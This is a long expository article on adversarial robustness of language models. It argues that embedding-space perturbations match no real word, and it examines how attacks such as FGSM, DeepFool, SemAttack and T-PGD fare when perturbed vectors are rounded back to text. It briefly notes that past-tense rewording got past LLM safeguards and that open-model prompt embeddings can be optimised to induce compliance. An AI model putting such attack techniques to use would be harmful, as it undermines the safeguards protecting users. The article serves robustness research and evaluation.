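# Embedding-space perturbations that match no word, and what they mean for claims about text robustness

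## How models turn words into vectors, and what a robustness claim asserts

A language model is a computer program that converts each word into a list of real numbers, called a vector, and does arithmetic on the vectors. To test how easily a model makes mistakes, researchers often change the vectors slightly instead of changing the words. Such a change is called an embedding-space perturbation. Although the technique makes sense for images, where it originated, because a slightly altered image is still an image, a slightly altered word vector almost never corresponds to a word, so nobody could have typed the input being tested. How much the test can reveal about text depends on how the model maps words to vectors and on what exactly a claim of "robustness" asserts.

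### From a film review to a prediction

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) uses the film review "the movie was good" to compare definitions of robustness. Before a sentiment classifier can label this review positive or negative, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token must come from a fixed, finite list called the vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists vocabulary sizes of 196,608 tokens for Upstage's language model Solar Open and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

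Each token has an index, which is its place in the vocabulary. The model stores an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. If the four tokens of the review have the indices 12, 871, 40 and 305, the model fetches those rows, and each row is the embedding of its token. The textbook chapter *Transformers* also describes this step as multiplying a one-hot vector for each token by the matrix. The vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's index and a 0 everywhere else, so the multiplication keeps only that token's row.

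The model in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and 7,168 numbers per embedding, so its table holds more than a billion numbers. The four-token review would enter the network as 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers. The network's layers then mix and transform the vectors to produce scores, and a final function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "positive" gets 0.8 and "negative" gets 0.2, the prediction is positive.

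*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a function from vectors of real numbers to vectors of real numbers. Under this description, the network doesn't use the text after the embedding lookup, so it returns a prediction for any 28,672 numbers, whether or not they came from a sentence.

Every token has a vector, but the vocabulary is finite and the embedding space is continuous, so almost all vectors in that space correspond to no token. For example, suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (0.50, 0.20) and "nice" at (0.58, 0.26). Adding (0.03, −0.04) to "good" gives (0.53, 0.16). The network can process this vector, but it is off-vocabulary, meaning that no row of the embedding table contains it.

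In many language models, the output layer predicts the next token by comparing a vector with every token and giving each one a score, often using the transpose of the embedding matrix. This produces a ranking for any vector, so it doesn't work as a reverse lookup from vectors to tokens, and the top-ranked token is no evidence that the vector belonged to a token.

### Why image methods moved to embeddings

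An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err, usually created by very slightly changing an input that the model handles correctly. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on the network's scale, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

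Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, is short:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the error. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the error. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error.

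Goodfellow and his co-authors use a linear model to explain why such small steps have such large effects. If the model has n inputs and weights of average size m, this perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. An embedded text also has thousands of inputs (28,672 for four tokens in the example above), so there is reason to expect a similar effect there.

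Pixels are discrete too, since a valid pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) treats the values as continuous, finds a perturbation, and then rounds each value to the nearest whole number. Rounding only slightly weakens the attack, and a search that changes one pixel at a time can restore the lost strength where it matters. Rounding can do more harm to very small perturbations, which may be smaller than one step between values. But valid pixel values are closely and evenly spaced, so the nearest one is never more than half a step away.

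Words do not lie on a grid as pixel values do. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) names two difficulties this causes: it is not clear exactly how to measure the distance between two texts, and a gradient-guided search needs an input that can change gradually. One-hot codes show both difficulties. Any two different one-hot vectors are exactly √2 apart, so "good" is as far from "nice" as it is from "carburettor", and there is no valid code in between. Changing a single word can also make a large difference to a human reader. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that adding "not" can reverse a sentence's sentiment, whereas a picture of a panda still shows a panda after a minor change.

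These difficulties seem to disappear after the embedding lookup, where the input consists of real numbers, distances are easy to compute, and gradients exist. For this reason, *PerturbScore* (2023) describes the embedding output as the only place where continuous perturbations can enter a language model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) likewise lists mapping text to continuous data and then borrowing an attack from computer vision as one possible approach.

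Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) took this route to train text classifiers in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They wrote that a perturbed embedding maps to no word and that an adversary presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so they offered their method as a way to make classifiers generalise better, not as a defence. Even so, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska judged five years later that much of language research had adopted the notion of robustness used for images as its working standard.

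### What the numbers measure

A robustness test needs a limit on how far the input may move. The usual limit is a norm ball, the set of all vectors within a radius ε of the original, and its shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The step from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.53, 0.16) has an L2 length of 0.05 and an L-infinity length of 0.04, so it is within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.04 but outside an L2 ball of the same radius. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known. The difference between the norms can be much larger when there are many coordinates. Moving each of 7,168 coordinates by 0.01 is a step of 0.01 in L-infinity and about 0.85 in L2.

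Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 27 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then 63 per cent. The attack success rate is 30 per cent if one counts only the reviews that the classifier originally labelled correctly, but researchers do not all count the same way. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. With only two labels, as in sentiment classification, the two goals are the same.

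Strictly, a robust prediction should stay the same at every point in the ball, but no one can test them all. In practice, robust accuracy is accuracy under the attacks that someone ran, and a better attack may lower it. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input in a stated region changes the model's prediction. For example, it could prove that the review stays positive wherever the vector for "good" moves within an L-infinity distance of 0.04. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, treat attacks and certificates as bounds on the largest change in output that any allowed input can cause. A successful attack gives a lower bound on that change, and a certificate gives an upper bound. They add that the gap between the two bounds is wide, and that the size of large language models makes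 it worse.

Adversarial training tries to improve the worst case by training the model on inputs altered to raise its error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ in S the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation δ in an allowed set S, such as a norm ball, and the outer step adjusts the parameters θ so that even this perturbation does little harm. This training helps a good deal on images. Goodfellow and his co-authors cut a network's error on adversarial images of handwritten digits from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89 per cent accuracy under their strongest attacks on handwritten digits, but only 46 per cent on small colour photographs. Both results are for the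 set S that the researchers chose, and the formula allows S to include perturbations that no camera or keyboard could produce.

That requirement belongs in the threat model, the statement of what an attacker can see and change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system. For text, knowledge and capability are worth separating, because an attacker may have a full copy of the embedding matrix but be able to enter only characters, not vectors, in a website's text box. Carlini and colleagues note that most work on adversarial examples implicitly assumes direct access to the model's input features, and they name language modelling as a domain where this assumption may not hold.

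Anyone who has downloaded an openly released model can run it on any vectors, including ones that match no word. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) treats this as a genuine danger, because an attacker can adjust the vectors of a prompt directly until the model becomes likely to comply. Users of a company's hosted chatbot cannot supply vectors directly, so for that setting off-vocabulary vectors are only a laboratory tool. A success rate measured in one setting therefore does not apply to the other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the general point that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared across different ones.

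### Three claims behind one word

When a paper calls a language model robust, it may be making any of three claims.

The model may be stable under small vector changes, meaning that the prediction f(x′) equals f(x) for every x′ in a norm ball around the embedded text x. For "the movie was good", this covers infinitely many inputs, and the definition does not require them to correspond to words.

The model may instead be stable under word replacements that keep the meaning, so that "the film was good" and "the film was nice" both come out positive. Here the inputs are real texts, made by replacing words with others from a substitution set, which lists the replacements allowed for each word. The number of texts is finite but grows fast with length. If each word can either stay or be replaced by one of five substitutes, a four-word review has 6⁴ = 1,296 versions, which a computer can check one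 by one. Miyato and colleagues count an average of 239 words per film review in the IMDB collection. With five substitutes per word, a review of that length would have more than 10¹⁸⁵ versions.

Words with nearby vectors can have opposite meanings, because many embeddings place words together when they occur in similar contexts, and opposites do. Roth and colleagues give "fast" and "slow", and "east" and "west", as examples. A ball around "good" that is wide enough to include "nice" may also include "bad". If it does, a classifier that gives the same label throughout the ball will be wrong about "the movie was bad". Single-word replacements also cover only a small part of how language varies. As La Malfa and Kwiatkowska observe, passing every replacement test on "the movie was good" shows nothing about how a model handles "an enjoyable thriller".

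The last claim is that the model is safe against an attacker who can only type. The attacker need not stay near any original text or keep its length. Schwinn and colleagues describe the usual threat model for large language models as one that sets no limit on distance and requires only that the changes be discrete changes to language. They cite work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading models of the time. A norm ball around the original request may well not contain such a rewording. If the new version is one token longer, it has 7,168 more coordinates in a model of the size described above, and so lies in a different space.

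La Malfa and Kwiatkowska prove that if a prediction holds throughout a norm ball, it holds for every real text whose embedding lies inside that ball, since those embeddings are a subset of the ball's vectors. The converse generally fails, because a model may be right on every real text in the ball and wrong at some point between them.

For images, Carlini and colleagues write that robustness in a norm ball does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but that a lack of the first almost certainly implies a lack of the second. The second inference is reasonable when the attacker can set the pixels. It is much less secure for text, because the model may fail at a point in embedding space that no sentence reaches. Such a failure may make a model look weaker against text attacks than it is, and stability within the ball may make it look stronger than it is if the texts that matter lie outside.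 The question is when evidence of stability under small vector changes supports a claim about meaning-preserving replacements, or about an attacker who can only enter text.

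## Why a perturbed vector almost never matches a word

A vocabulary is finite, so a perturbed vector is very unlikely to match a word exactly. That alone doesn't determine what we can learn about text from an embedding-space test, because valid pixel values are also isolated points, and rounding an altered image to them usually does little harm. Word vectors, however, are farther apart than pixel values.

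### A finite set of points

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A finite set of points has no volume, so if a perturbation is drawn from a continuous distribution, such as Gaussian noise, the probability that the perturbed vector exactly matches a token's embedding is zero. The same is true of longer texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts, but they are still a finite set of points in a space of 4d dimensions.

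Adversarial perturbations are not random, so they need a separate argument. If an attacker fixes a direction and varies only the length of the step, at most V − 1 lengths can reach another token's vector, and in almost every direction none does. The gradient of a classifier's error depends on the layers after the embedding lookup, and its calculation doesn't use the other rows of the table, so a gradient step would land exactly on a word only by coincidence.

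A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many vectors. This limit makes no practical difference, because an embedding of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible bit patterns, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

### The half-distance rule

Rounding replaces a perturbed vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes this using Voronoi cells. A token's cell is the region of space closer to its embedding than to any other token's, so rounding undoes every perturbation that stays inside the original token's cell.

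A short proof gives a safe minimum size for the cell. Let e be the embedding of the original word, m the distance from e to the nearest other embedding, and δ a perturbation shorter than m/2. For any other embedding w, the triangle inequality gives

‖(e + δ) − w‖ ≥ ‖e − w‖ − ‖δ‖ ≥ m − ‖δ‖ > m/2 > ‖δ‖

The perturbed vector is exactly ‖δ‖ away from e and further than that from every other word, so rounding returns the original word.

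Half the distance is the limit only for a step aimed straight at the nearest neighbour. In other directions the attacker has to go further. Comparing squared distances shows that the perturbed vector is closer to w than to e exactly when

‖δ‖ · cos θ > ‖w − e‖ / 2

where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the line from e to w. In the two-number example from the previous section, "good" at (0.50, 0.20) and "nice" at (0.58, 0.26) are 0.10 apart. A step of 0.06 straight towards "nice" reaches (0.548, 0.236), which rounds to "nice". The perturbation (0.03, −0.04) is at right angles to that line, so its cosine is zero and no multiple of it, however long, would round to "nice".

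The rule limits what a proof over a small norm ball can establish about text. If the radius is below m, the ball contains only one real word, the original. The same holds for a whole text of fixed length if m is the smallest such distance among its words. A proof that the prediction stays the same throughout this ball therefore covers only one real text, the one the model had already classified.

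At larger radii, a vector at distance ε from the original can round to a word as much as 2ε from the original, so the rounded text may lie outside the ball that the test allows. Rounding can also destroy the effect the attacker wanted. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that rounding usually moves an optimised vector too far for it to keep its effect.

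### How far apart tokens lie in trained models

*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between 4,096 tokens from each of eight language models and the rest of that model's vocabulary. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs of tokens were nearly at right angles. The average similarity was between 0.016 and 0.030, depending on the model, and between 94.8 and 99.9 per cent of pairs were within 0.1 of zero.

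Each token's nearest neighbour was closer, with an average cosine between 0.23 for Qwen3-8B and 0.49 for Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct. If all embeddings have the same length L, two embeddings with cosine c are L√(2(1 − c)) apart. A typical pair is then about 1.4L apart, and a nearest neighbour is about 1.0L to 1.24L away. So the nearest other token is not much closer than a random one, and by the half-distance rule even a perfectly aimed step has to be about half as long as the embedding before rounding returns a different token. Some tokens have much closer neighbours than these averages. In Moonlight, one token in a hundred has a neighbour with a cosine above 0.8, which brings the boundary down to about 0.3L.

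A random step has to be far longer than an aimed one to change which token is nearest, because in thousands of dimensions it has almost no component towards any particular token. Jia and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of one model with 4,096 dimensions and about 130,000 tokens. The noise had to be about 14 times as long as the embedding before half of the noisy embeddings were closer to another token than to their own. The researchers measured closeness by cosine, which agrees with nearest-distance rounding only when all embeddings have equal length, but this can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.5 and 14.

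When a perturbed vector does cross into another token's cell, the new token may be only a variant of the original word. Guha (2026) found in *Representational Capacity* that many nearest neighbours are spelling variants, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". These neighbourhoods are also similar across models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that most tokens can be written as nearly the same weighted sum of their nearest neighbours in different language models.

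The embeddings of older models are arranged less evenly. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) tabulates the input embeddings of 13 of these models, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The average cosines range from 0.02 to 0.53, and the lengths vary much more. Combining the average length and cosine for each model gives a typical distance between two tokens of about 1.5 in the uncased base version of BERT, 4.8 in the smallest GPT-2 and 718 in the small version of T5. A radius of 1 is therefore two-thirds of the way to a typical token in BERT, a fifth of the way in GPT-2 and about a thousandth of the way in T5, so radii can't be meaningfully compared across models without these distances.

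### Free steps and steps towards a word

Distance is only half of the comparison, because an attacker wants to raise the model's error, not to travel. For a small perturbation δ of one word's vector, the increase in the error is approximately g · δ, where g is the gradient. An attacker who can move freely steps along the gradient and gains

ε‖g‖

for a step of length ε. A step of the same length towards a real word gains

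ε‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is now the angle between the gradient and the line to that word. If the gradient has length 2 and the step length 0.1, the free step raises the error by about 0.2. A step towards a word at a cosine of 0.27 raises it by about 0.054.

How good a cosine can the attacker hope for? Suppose the directions from the original word to the V others were random. The chance that a random direction has a cosine above t with the gradient is at most e^(−dt²/2), so the expected number of words above t is at most V·e^(−dt²/2). This falls to one when

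t = √(2 ln V / d)

For V = 50,000 and d = 300, the cosine is 0.27, so the best word would have about a quarter of the free step's effect. Adding dimensions makes the cosine smaller, while adding words raises it only slightly because it depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to a randomly arranged vocabulary.

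This is a heuristic, and Jia and colleagues calculated that even for random embeddings, with about 130,000 candidates, the formula overestimates the best value by about 9 per cent. Their corrected figure corresponds to a best cosine of only 0.07 in 4,096 dimensions. The steps also all start from the same word, so their directions are not independent. If the embeddings are random and of equal length, and the gradient is unrelated to the original word, the best cosine is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 0.19 instead of 0.27.

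Trained embeddings are not random, and their structure can push the figure up or down. If words differ mainly along a few directions, the formula should use the number of those directions, not the full dimension. For example, if 50,000 words varied in only 50 of 300 dimensions, the best-matching word could have a cosine of up to about 0.66 with a gradient inside those 50 dimensions, but close to zero with a gradient outside them. A sentiment classifier's gradient may well align more with directions along which words differ, since training adjusts the classifier to use those differences. Guha speculates that related tokens such as "cat" and "dog" lean towards a common feature direction, which would have this effect.

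An attacker limited to real words is at a disadvantage when all embeddings share a common component. Guha identified a class of models, most of which use one table for both input and output tokens, where the average cosine between embeddings is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. The embeddings in these models all point partly in the same direction. If they all contain the same amount of this common direction, it cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another, so replacing a word can't move the input along it, but an unrestricted perturbation can. When the gradient has a large component in this direction, the best real word will do worse than the random estimate suggests.

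A gradient step is an inefficient way to reach another word. With a cosine of 0.27 between the step and the direction to that word, the step would have to be almost twice as long as the distance to the word before rounding gave that word instead of the original.

### An example from film reviews

In their IMDB experiments, Miyato and colleagues used 256-dimensional word vectors, scaled so that each coordinate has a variance of 1 when frequent words count more heavily. They compared their training methods at a radius of 5.0, which worked well for both but wasn't each method's tuned optimum. The radius applies to a whole review, and reviews average 239 words.

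If the perturbation divides evenly among the words, each vector moves by

5.0 / √239 ≈ 0.32

For two words drawn independently from running text, each coordinate of the difference has a variance of 2. The typical distance between them is therefore

√(2 × 256) ≈ 22.6

An evenly shared perturbation moves each word about 1.4 per cent of the way to a typical other word.

Two objections are that the perturbation doesn't have to be divided evenly among words, and that nearest neighbours are closer than typical pairs. In the extreme case, the gradient could put the whole 5.0 on one word. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, the closest neighbour of "great" is at a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of 0.244. The typical length of an embedding under their scaling is √256 = 16. If both words have that length, they are 11.2 apart, and the boundary between them is 5.6 away. Even if the whole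 perturbation for a 239-word review were applied to "great" and aimed straight at its nearest neighbour, the result would still round back to "great". The margin is narrow, though, and words with shorter embeddings or closer neighbours could cross the boundary.

Real words also have an advantage in this comparison, because a substitution is a much longer step than 0.32 and can do considerable damage even when its direction is poor. For 50,000 words, 256 dimensions and a gradient spread evenly over the review, the random estimate with the √2 correction gives a best cosine of about 0.2. On a linear calculation, one unrestricted substitution would raise the error by about 6 per cent as much as the full perturbation of length 5.0, so about 17 substitutions, or 7 per cent of the review, would have the same effect. Those substitutions could use any words, including ones that ruin the sentence.

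The linear calculation is also least reliable at this range. Roth and colleagues explain that many attacks rank substitutions this way, by multiplying the gradient by the proposed change in the vector. This assumes that the error is nearly linear around the input and that the other words stay fixed. They doubt that either assumption usually holds, although searches that make both assumptions still tend to find a successful attack. An estimate good enough for choosing candidates may still be badly wrong about how much each substitution increases the error.

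### Neighbours that are not synonyms

Even when a perturbation does reach another word, that word's closeness in embedding space is weak evidence that a reader would accept it as a replacement. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, the nearest neighbours of "good" are, in order, "great", "decent", "bad", "excellent", "Good", "fine" and "nice". "Bad" would reverse a review's verdict, yet it ranks ahead of four reasonable replacements. Adversarial training moved "bad" out of the ten nearest neighbours.

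In this model, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" is 0.361. If the two embeddings have equal lengths, any ball around "good" that includes "excellent" or "nice" also includes "bad", so no single sentiment label can be correct for the whole ball.

Like opposites, words for the same kind of concept can lie close together despite differing in meaning. Roth and colleagues give the example of "English", "American" and "Australian". The lookup table also has only one vector per token, however many senses the token has, so "right" has the same neighbours at the same distances in "the right answer" and "the right hand". Researchers can adjust the vectors to bring synonyms together and push related words apart, but a single vector still cannot represent two senses separately.

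### The two errors of a norm ball

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) describe the regions that earlier methods drew around words as "not inclusive enough or unnecessarily large", and a norm ball can be both at once.

The region of allowed perturbations is too large because almost every point in it matches no word. Changing the region's shape reduces this excess but doesn't remove it. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses the smallest box, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, that contains a word's whole substitution set. If the set contains only two words that differ in all 300 coordinates, the box has 2³⁰⁰ corners, and only two of them are words. Dong and colleagues instead use the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the allowed words. For two words, this is the straight line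 between them, the smallest convex region that contains both. A point halfway along that line is still very unlikely to be a word, so Dong and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single real substitute.

The ball is also too small, because it leaves out acceptable replacements that lie far away. Measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest that this is hard to fix in a large language model. If all embeddings have the same length L, about 95 per cent or more of the vocabulary lies between 1.34L and 1.48L from any typical token, and only a handful of tokens are much closer. A ball of radius 1.2L may contain a few spelling variants. Extending it to 1.5L to include a synonym that is no closer than a random token would bring in nearly the whole vocabulary. No radius would include a synonym that the tokenizer splits into a different number of tokens.

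No radius makes the ball include all of a word's synonyms and nothing else. A ball large enough to take in the missing synonyms also takes in unrelated words. Shrinking the ball excludes real replacements, and however small it gets, it still contains infinitely many vectors that match no word.

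## Experiments that round perturbed vectors back to words

By the half-distance rule, rounding completely undoes a small enough perturbation, but the rule can't be used to calculate how much of an attack survives when some words do change. Researchers can measure this by running an attack and recording the classifier's accuracy twice, first on the perturbed vectors and then on the text produced by rounding them to words. The model, inputs and attack are the same both times, so any difference in accuracy comes from rounding.

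### An early before-and-after table

Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, ran this comparison with GloVe, a published table of word vectors from Stanford. They used IMDB film reviews and two sets of Reuters news articles, Reuters-2 with two classes and Reuters-5 with five. They looked up the vectors for each text, applied one of three attacks borrowed from image research, and replaced every perturbed vector with the nearest one in the GloVe table. One of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the same amount ε.

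The researchers posted the manuscript on 22 January 2018 and withdrew it two days later, noting that it lacked some crucial details and that they would resubmit a full version. The figures below come from the withdrawn version, so they are better treated as an early illustration of the effect than as a reliable measurement of its size.

| Collection | ε | Accuracy on vectors | Accuracy on recovered text | Gap |
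|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters-2 | 0.25 | 1.5% | 96.8% | 95.3 points |
| Reuters-2 | 0.40 | 1.5% | 65.0% | 63.5 points |
| IMDB | 0.40 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 1.2 points |

The classifier labelled 98.5 per cent of unaltered Reuters-2 articles correctly. At ε = 0.25, the attack lowered accuracy by 97.0 points on the perturbed vectors but by only 1.7 points on the recovered text, so less than 2 per cent of the loss remained after rounding. Accuracy would have stayed at 98.5 per cent if every word had rounded back to itself, so at least 1.7 per cent of the articles came back with a word changed. Gong and colleagues attribute the gap to the nearest-neighbour search, which they describe as a strong form of denoising.

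At ε = 0.40, accuracy on the vectors is still 1.5 per cent, but accuracy on the text falls to 65.0 per cent, so about a third of the loss in accuracy now remains after rounding. The vector accuracy probably could not fall further. With two classes, it would be exactly 1.5 per cent if the attack flipped every prediction, including the 1.5 per cent that were already wrong. Judged by vector accuracy alone, the two step sizes look equally harmful, although their effects on text are very different.

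Larger steps change more words because they bring more of the vocabulary within reach. The sign method moves a word's vector by a length of ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. If d is 300, the step is about 4.3 long at ε = 0.25 and 6.9 at ε = 0.40. At a cosine of 0.27, the earlier random estimate for the best-aligned word, the smaller step can reach words up to 2.3 away and the larger one words up to 3.7 away. The reach grows by 60 per cent whatever the value of d.

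The sign method also moves every word in the text the same distance, unless some gradient entries are exactly zero. "The" moves as far as "terrible", even if the prediction depends heavily on "terrible" and hardly at all on "the". Which words change then depends on how close and how well aligned their neighbours are, so many of the changes may not help the attack.

On IMDB the gap has almost closed at ε = 0.40. The accuracies alone don't show why it closes there and not on Reuters-2. Film reviews are long, which gives the attack many words to change, and a verdict may depend on a few evaluative words whose neighbours include their opposites. The topic of a news article may survive similar changes, since the neighbours of a word such as "oil" are probably other words about energy. These are guesses, and a difference between the two classifiers could also explain the result.

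### What the recovered text looks like

A matching pair of scores shows that the attack still works after rounding, but not that the recovered text means what the original meant. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, rounding turned "cliché" into "TahitiNut". That perturbation came from DeepFool, which looks for the shortest route across the classifier's decision boundary, rather than from the sign method, but the rounding step was the same. A nearest-neighbour search returns the entry with the closest vector, even if that entry isn't an ordinary word.

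A worse problem is that some replacements are ordinary words that can change a text's meaning. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, found that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some word embeddings. If rounding makes that swap in a negative review, the review may become positive. A classifier that changes its answer is then correct, but the experiment scores it against the old label and records an error. Such cases could account for some of the fall to 13.3 per cent on IMDB, and only human readers could determine how much.

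Gong and colleagues judged the quality of their texts by Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far the words of one text must move in embedding space to become the words of another. They reported that this distance was closely related to quality, and that changing a single word altered the label in many cases. But because the distance is computed from word vectors, it has the same weakness described earlier for norm balls, since replacing "good" with "bad" produces only a small distance.

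Later researchers were less impressed with the texts. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises the method for treating all tokens as equally vulnerable and calls the output "word-salad". When Li and colleagues ran the method, their results suggested something between word-salad and the few changed words that Gong and colleagues describe. The sign method changed between 8.7 and 10.6 per cent of words in IMDB reviews averaging 216 words, or roughly 19 to 23 words per review. That is enough to make a review read oddly, though most of it would still be intact.

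### Text attacks that rounding misses

Li and colleagues ran both the sign method and DeepFool with nearest-neighbour rounding, as baselines for their own attack. They tested each of three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word) on both IMDB and a collection of shorter film reviews. They scored only the rounded text and not the perturbed vectors, so their results don't show how much rounding changed the attacks' success.

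The sign method with rounding succeeded in 25.0 to 41.1 per cent of cases, and DeepFool with rounding in 23.9 to 35.2 per cent. Changing a random tenth of the words succeeded in only 0.8 to 2.7 per cent. In each of the six combinations, the rounded sign method succeeded more than 13 times as often as random changes, so some of the information in the gradient evidently survives rounding.

The researchers' own attack edits the text directly, with misspellings and near-synonyms, and never uses a perturbed vector. On the same models and data, it succeeded in 80.2 to 95.2 per cent of cases while changing 4.2 to 10.2 per cent of the words. The rounded attacks therefore missed most of these classifiers' weakness to text changes. On the LSTM and the short reviews, they succeeded 25 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the direct edits, so someone who ran only the rounded attacks might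 have called the model fairly robust.

Rounding a perturbed article tests only one text, the nearest one, out of an enormous number of possible rewordings. If that text fools the classifier, a text attack exists, but if it doesn't, the other rewordings remain untested. The 96.8 per cent accuracy on Reuters-2 at ε = 0.25 shows that the attack was far less effective in words than on the vectors. It doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy against all possible rewordings, which could be far lower.

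### Rounding while the search continues

Gong and colleagues' procedure converts vectors back to words only after the optimisation has finished. The attack finds a vector that raises the error, and rounding then moves it to a word's vector without regard to the error. An obvious remedy is to convert the vectors back to tokens repeatedly during the search, so that the attacker can test real texts and continue searching if they fail.

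*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) begins by giving every token a short list of permitted replacements, made up of misspellings, synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and words that the language model BERT represents similarly in context. The BERT candidates can reflect the different senses of a word, which a single embedding cannot separate. They include words such as "encountered" when "experienced" is a verb, and "skilled" and "trained" when it is an adjective. The combined lists contain about 12 candidates on average.

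The attack then looks for a perturbation e* that minimises

‖e*‖ + c · g(x′)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is low when the classifier mislabels the altered text x′, and the constant c balances the two terms. After every gradient step, the method replaces each perturbed vector with the nearest token on that word's list. Most words don't change because their perturbed vectors are still closest to the original word's vector.

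Removing other candidate words can only enlarge the region that rounds to the original word, so the short lists do not make words easier to change. The lists do rule out replacements like "TahitiNut", and the repeated cycles allow a perturbation to grow until it reaches one of the permitted words.

Wang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier that assigns Yelp reviews one of five ratings. They report that the attack caused a wrong rating in 97.6 per cent of cases, changing 4.3 per cent of words. When it had to produce a particular rating, usually the most opposite one, it succeeded in 93.8 per cent of cases and changed 10.2 per cent of words. Success in causing any wrong rating varied with the source of candidate replacements, from 42.4 per cent with misspellings alone to 84.6 per cent with WordNet synonyms and 91.3 per cent with BERT's contextual neighbours.

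The 97.6 per cent success rate slightly overstates the attack's effect, because it appears to include reviews that the classifier already got wrong. The classifier's accuracy was 70.6 per cent before the attack and 2.4 per cent after it, and 97.6 is 100 minus 2.4. Calculated this way, an attack that changed nothing would score 29.4 per cent. Counting only the reviews that the classifier got right before the attack gives (70.6 − 2.4) / 70.6, or 96.6 per cent, so the correction is small here.

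The human checks are fairly reassuring. Annotators saw 50 original and 50 altered Yelp texts and chose between the true label and the attack's target label for each. They chose the true label for 95.6 per cent of the originals and 93.9 per cent of the altered texts, while BERT got every altered text wrong. But the choice was easy, because the wrong option was typically the opposite verdict. Annotators might still have chosen the true label for a text whose meaning had shifted from one star to three. In a separate test, five annotators rated each altered text's language quality from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52, about the same as for the best competing attack, but the researchers give no rating for the original texts, so we can't tell how much quality was lost.

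### Decoding with a language model

T-PGD, the method in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), uses BERT to turn perturbed embeddings back into words instead of rounding to the nearest embedding, and it has no lists of permitted words. It passes the perturbed embeddings through several BERT layers and then through the masked-language-model head, the output layer trained to fill in missing words. The head scores every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a candidate sentence. The BERT layers add information about the surrounding words to each vector, so the head can favour a word that suits the sentence.

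A run starts by masking one random word and adding a little random noise to the embeddings. At each step the attacker decodes a sentence and compares it with the original using a program that measures similarity of meaning. A sentence that is new and more similar to the original than earlier candidates goes to the classifier under attack. If it changes the label, is similar enough and contains no antonyms of the original words, the search is over. Otherwise the attacker updates the perturbation δ:

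δ ← Proj(δ + α · g / ‖g‖)

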